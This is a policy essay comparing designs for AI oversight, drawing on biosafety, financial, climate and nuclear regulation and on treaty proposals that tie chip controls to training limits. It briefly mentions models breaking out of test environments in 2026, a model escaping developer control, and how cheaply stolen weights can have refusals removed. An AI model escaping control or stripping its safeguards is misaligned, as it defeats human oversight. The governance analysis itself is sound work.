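The parallel with AI is fairly close. The select agent list works like an export control list, since it covers named items no matter who holds them. Deciding whether a risky experiment should go ahead is similar to deciding whether to train or release a model. But biologists have studied their hazards for much longer and can usually say what a listed pathogen does.

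GAO has repeatedly found gaps in oversight. In 2009 it reported that no federal agency was responsible for tracking high-containment laboratories nationwide or judging the risk from their growth. The number of laboratories at the second-highest safety level that were registered to hold listed agents had risen from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. GAO recommended that the government choose a single body to evaluate high-containment laboratories as a whole.

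In 2016 GAO looked at pathogens that laboratories had wrongly believed they had killed. The select agent programme had identified ten such incidents between 2003 and 2015, and GAO found eleven more. One reason for the gap was that officials had no clear and consistent definition of inactivation. Defining an AI incident is now proving similarly difficult in European and Californian rules. In the best-known case, an army laboratory in Utah sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over more than a decade.

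Some work escapes oversight because it is neither on the select agent list nor federally funded. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse, which held a private laboratory with containers labeled with the names of various infectious agents. The CDC saw no evidence of select agents, so the strictest federal rules did not apply. That autumn, scientists at Boston University had published an experiment that combined two strains of the coronavirus. Their university and the city's health authority had approved it, but NIH officials complained that nobody had consulted them. The university replied that it had not used NIH money for the experiment.

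These gaps support the case for a single agency. David Gillum, a biosafety specialist, has proposed a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency, which could oversee work on a pathogen from the grant application through storage. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act is narrower. It would create an independent board to review federal funding for high-risk research, so it would not have covered the warehouse in Reedley.

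That limit points to a weakness in the argument that merging regulators closes gaps. The warehouse was unregulated because no statute covered it, and merging the existing offices would not have changed that. Similarly, combining BIS with CAISI would not give anyone a record of a training run on rented chips in Ohio. Congress would have to extend the law, which it could do without merging the agencies.

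In the pathogen case, the aims of safety and security can also conflict. Safety officers want staff to report every spill and discuss it openly with other laboratories, while security officers want as few people as possible to know which pathogens a laboratory stores. Strict security also makes research more expensive. Dias and colleagues estimated in 2010 that each published paper on anthrax or Ebola cost two to five times as much research money after the new laws of 2001 and 2002, though part of that increase may reflect the large amount of new funding. A merged AI office would have similar arguments, because a full account of how a thief stole one company's model weights would help its competitors protect theirs but might also help other thieves.

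The most damaging conflict of interest is that NIH oversees research it also funds, and the CDC and the Agriculture Department run laboratories that hold the agents their own programme regulates. GAO criticised this lack of independence in 2017. A new agency made from these parts would keep much of the conflict if it stayed under the same health secretary.

In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in Surrey and infected nearby farms. Britain's environment department regulated work with animal pathogens there and was also a major customer of the site's main institute. Sir Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the rules, recommended a single framework for human and animal pathogens, with the independent Health and Safety Executive as inspector. The government accepted his recommendation, which joined two protective tasks and took regulation of animal pathogens away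 from a department that needed the laboratory's work.

The distinction therefore holds, but it needs a qualification. Splitting compatible tasks between bodies does leave gaps, but merging the bodies helps only if the law covers the cases that fell into those gaps and the new body does not fund, run or depend on what it oversees.

### Why the cases cannot prove the point

Governments reorganise regulators after disasters, when much else changes too. After Three Mile Island, the NRC hired inspectors and rewrote its rules, but utilities frightened by the accident also improved their training. British banks had to hold far more capital after 2008, whoever supervised them. Nobody can observe how the same industry would have done in those years under its old regulator, so the effect of the reorganisation is hard to isolate.

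Disasters are also too rare for counting them to show whether a reorganization worked. MMS existed for 28 years before Deepwater Horizon. If spills of that size occurred at random, once every 28 years on average, and the 2011 split did nothing to prevent them, the chance of having none in the 15 years before the two bureaus merged again would still be nearly 60 percent. The absence of such a spill is therefore almost no evidence that the split worked. Judged by the worst accident alone, the AEC did better than the NRC, though the AEC had approved construction of the reactor that melted.

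Inquiries are also biased, because they examine arrangements that have just failed and not combined agencies where nothing went wrong. The Coast Guard shared responsibility for the safety of Deepwater Horizon, so the rig had the kind of second regulator that is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes. Few reformers asked why this overlap had not helped, because they were looking for a conflict of interest.

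Financial supervision allows a somewhat better comparison, because many countries have tried each model. Čihák and Podpiera's 2006 paper, *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?*, compared how well national supervisors met international standards. Countries with a fully integrated supervisor scored higher on insurance and securities and treated the sectors more consistently. They did not have significantly fewer staff, which counts against the hope that a single AI office would reduce the need for scarce experts. Masciandaro, Pansini and Quintyn found in a 2011 paper that economies with more consolidated supervision tended to be less resilient in the 2008–09 crisis.

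The two results can both be right, since a supervisor may meet every written standard and still miss a crisis. Neither shows causation, because countries choose their own model, and those with large, complicated banks may be both more likely to merge their supervisors and more exposed to a crash. Countries with the twin model also had mixed results. Australia came through 2008 well, but the Netherlands rescued several of its largest banks.

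AI regulators might learn sooner whether a reorganisation has worked. Models broke out of their test environments several times in 2026, so a change in the rate of breakouts could show within a few years, whereas a change in the rate of oil spills would take generations to show. Governments would have to require reports of near misses and define them the same way before and after any reorganisation. Even then, the count would probably rise at first, because a better regulator hears about more near misses.

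## One international body or several

Within a country, a legislature can decide how many regimes to have. If Congress ordered BIS to share its records with evaluators, BIS would have to comply, and a developer that objected could not opt out. No authority has this power over states. A government joins an international body only if it chooses to, can usually leave, and faces penalties only when other governments are willing to impose them.

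Combining the three tasks therefore has an extra drawback between states, because each duty in a treaty gives some government another reason to stay out. A country willing to compare test results but not to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres could sign a treaty on testing alone, but it would have to reject one that also required inspections. The United States and China have the most to inspect, and a strict body without them would supervise little of the world's frontier development.

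### What older institutions suggest

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for guidance in the history of other international bodies. They call governance centralised when a single institution has authority over an issue, and fragmented when the issue is covered by a patchwork of organisations with different members and often different rules. Trade is near the centralised end of this range, and environmental protection is near the fragmented end.

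Central bodies tend to have more political power. Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Environmental protection has no body as powerful, and its treaties have sometimes conflicted. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, although these are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to correct this. AI rules could conflict in the same way if one body urged developers to publish model weights for the benefit of poorer countries while another tried to keep dangerous models private.

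A single body is also cheaper to belong to. There are hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings and reports, and poorer countries struggle to take part in them all. Several AI bodies would also have to compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

Speed is a reason to negotiate in smaller groups. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. An AI negotiation of that length ending in December 2026 would have begun in May 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-2 took a ten-thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

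A central body can be hard to reform, as the International Labour Organization was in the 1990s. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation, because it would block better attempts. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, but having many bodies doesn't guarantee protection from lobbying, since a large company can afford to send people to every meeting and a small charity can't.

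Strict rules also deter countries from joining. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected opposition in the US Senate, so they settled for pledges with few legal obligations, which a president could accept without the Senate's approval. This weakened the agreement for all the other parties, and the United States still withdrew later.

When several bodies cover the same subject, governments can choose whichever suits them, which is called forum shopping. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a United Nations development body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But forum shopping also led to the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, after campaigners and some governments gave up on a slower forum. Separate bodies can also come to cooperate. Many trade agreements came together in the WTO, though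 this took decades.

The historical evidence for central bodies is weaker than the WTO's record suggests. Cihon and colleagues concede that the WTO and other big economic institutions had American backing and may simply have reflected American power. They also considered AI as a whole, including driverless cars and autonomous weapons. A body for frontier models alone could work with far fewer members, because only a handful of countries have frontier developers or make advanced chips. This eases the conflict between strict rules and wide membership for testing and chips, but it does little for misuse, because people can misuse a model from anywhere.

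Robert Keohane and David Victor described a middle course in their 2011 article *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*. A regime complex is a loosely linked set of institutions that deal with parts of the same problem, none of them in overall charge. They argued that a well-made complex could do better than any comprehensive regime governments would accept, because it is more flexible and each country can commit to the parts it is ready for. But they were not optimistic that the climate complex would reduce emissions fast enough. A complex for AI might have one group of countries comparing tests, another coordinating chip exports and a third pursuing criminals.

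*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas by four factors: harm that crosses borders, companies' ability to move to lax countries, differences in governments' capacity, and the need for compatible rules. It finds strong benefits from international rules for model evaluation, incident monitoring and the oversight of cloud providers, but lower or mixed benefits for controls on the distribution of chips. The two parts of compute accountability, cloud oversight and chip controls, may therefore need different treatment, because developers can easily rent computing power from a provider in another country, while the few governments that control chip production can do a good deal to restrict distribution on their own.

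### The nuclear comparison

People who want an international AI agency often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. In 2023 the Pope and the UN Secretary-General were among those who suggested a similar body for AI. But the IAEA's two main protective jobs differ greatly in legal force, so the comparison supports different conclusions depending on which job it refers to.

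The IAEA's safeguards are binding. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must account for their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. The agency can refer a country that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council. Its safety standards, which aim to prevent accidents, are largely advisory. They bind a country in projects the agency assists, but otherwise each government decides how far to adopt them. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors and can shut them down.

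The IAEA's safeguards resemble compute accountability, since inspectors track a scarce physical input. Its safety standards are closer to model evaluation. The IAEA is therefore a reasonable precedent for a body that counts chips, but a poor one for a body that tests models and orders developers to fix them. It also shows that one institution can handle two tasks under different rules, so governments could assign both tasks to one body without accepting equal intrusion in both.

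Belfield blurs this distinction by using "safeguards" for both shared methods of testing models and the monitoring of data centres. If national testing institutes agreed on the best way to test a model for help with pathogens, the agreed method would be much more like an IAEA safety standard than a safeguard. A government could ignore it unless some other agreement attached a penalty.

Copying nuclear safeguards for AI raises two further problems. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers from compulsory inspection, and they open only the facilities they choose to. An AI agency on the same terms would have the least access in the United States and China, where it would need the most. Inspectors also know roughly how much plutonium a bomb requires, and that amount hardly changes, whereas the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls every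 year.

The IAEA's powers grew slowly as well. It opened in 1957, but governments settled its model agreement on inspections only in the early 1970s.

### Proposals that tie chips to safety rules

Belfield would link national regulation, an international AI agency and chip exports. The agency would grow out of cooperation between the national testing institutes, which would first run tests and share the results, then agree on common standards. Eventually the agency would check whether countries and companies met those standards. Inspections of the largest data centres would come last. American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, and AI developers would surely do the same. Belfield suggests that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips, to see whether anyone had tampered with the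 monitoring.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would start with a register of advanced chips, which could be set up using reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. Random audits and security features inside the chips would follow. Up to this point, the agency and the agreement could each work without the other.

The tasks depend on each other only in the agreement's final stage, when its members would stop selling advanced chips in quantity to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A government that wanted the chips would have to regulate its developers properly. The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that members may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards. The agency would judge compliance and the exporting countries would withhold the chips, so the plan can make chip sales conditional on compliance without putting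 the tasks under a single body.

The plan has a good chance of hurting countries that refuse, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the chip supply chain. Chips also go out of date too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile. But Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because of fears about espionage. It would have no influence over one of the two leading AI powers, except through chip controls that already exist. The exporters would also have to put safety ahead of sales for years, and the American decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a fee shows how easily a government can put sales first.

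*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. The organisation would check whether each country had adequate AI rules and enforced them. National regulators would deal with the developers, which would make it harder for foreign inspectors to steal company secrets. Civil aviation works similarly. A UN agency audits each country's oversight of its airlines, and the US aviation authority can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the agency's standards.

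Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. Governments would have some choice of domestic rules, but the rules they sketch closely link safety evaluation, misuse prevention and compute accountability. Developers, models trained with more than 10^24 operations and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would all need licences. A data centre could not serve an unlicensed developer.

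Countries could choose whether to join. The organisation could make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Treaties often fail because no government wants the trouble of punishing violators. Under this rule, punishment would be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. However, if one large market left, others could follow. Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the import ban, since a car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car.

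Belfield describes the choice between judging countries and judging projects as a matter of degree, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) combines the two. National agencies and an international office would both receive reports of how much computation AI developers used, and member countries would restrict exports of advanced hardware to non-members. The international agency could lower the limit on computation when better algorithms made a given amount more dangerous.

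### One treaty for chips and training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, proposes the fullest merger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which one technical body would oversee both chips and training. A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would supervise the body, and either country could veto the body's decisions.

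The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than developers have used for many existing models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval at the site from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a registered facility, where inspectors could monitor its use.

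The cluster limit links compute accountability to the training ban. Sixteen H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations at full capacity, and about five years at a more realistic 40 percent. Anyone secretly using no more chips than the limit allows could therefore break the training ban only very slowly. Neither limit would work well alone, because a ban on large runs is hard to check while anyone may own an unregistered cluster, and registering clusters doesn't restrict what their owners train.

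The best argument for giving both jobs to one international body is that somebody would need to lower both limits together as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. The draft treaty lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. It would also restrict research into better algorithms to slow the decline, which would be much more intrusive than counting chips and harder to verify.

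Even so, Scher and colleagues expect governments to divide these subjects among several agreements in practice. They point out that nuclear weapons have one treaty for the IAEA, another for non-proliferation and others for arms reduction. Two bodies could also adjust the limits together if their members agreed on a formula in advance.

In the test case, a foreign-owned developer rents American chips for a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and the three designs would treat it differently.

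| Design | Who learns of the run beforehand | Who could stop it | What limits the copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The national regulator, from the developer and the cloud provider | The regulator, once the law requires its approval | Controls on the thief's supply of new chips |
| Trager and colleagues | The national regulator, through licensing | The regulator, or a cloud provider that finds no licence | Import bans, if someone can trace the model |
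| Scher and colleagues | The technical body | Nobody would need to decide, because the run is 300 times the limit | A limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities |

All three would do more before training begins than current American law, which doesn't require anyone to report a training run on chips in Ohio. They would do less about the theft. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a thief could run a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, without exceeding the strictest limit. The draft treaty would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. The same chips could reach that total in 73 days at full capacity, and removing a model's refusals takes far less computation.

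### What governments have built by late 2026

Governments have built parts of a regime complex, with few links between them. Ten countries and the European Union agreed in 2024 to link their testing institutes in an international network, which first met that November. China is not a founding member. Members can compare methods and test models together, but the network cannot give orders to developers. CAISI, one of the largest members, has also become less useful because the US administration stopped it from publishing assessments in June 2026.

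Chip controls remain national. American allies such as Japan and the Netherlands have joined the United States in restricting exports, but each government issues its own licences, and no common body reviews them. The United States can therefore loosen its controls without any other government's approval, and it has never made chip sales depend on how well the buyer's country regulates AI.

Misuse prevention has its own arrangements, which are older than frontier AI. Police forces in many countries cooperate against computer crime under the Budapest Convention of 2001, but China and Russia have not joined it.

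The newest arrangement is a dialogue between the United States and China. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to it after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The US government calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Neither government is publicly known to have accepted any joint rule on testing or chips since then.

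An incident channel is still a sensible place to start. One government could use it to warn the other that a model had escaped its developer's control, without either opening its data centres to inspectors. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, but their later stages require inspectors at each other's data centres. China is outside the testing network and is the main target of American chip controls, so it would have little reason to trust a body that combined testing with chip controls.
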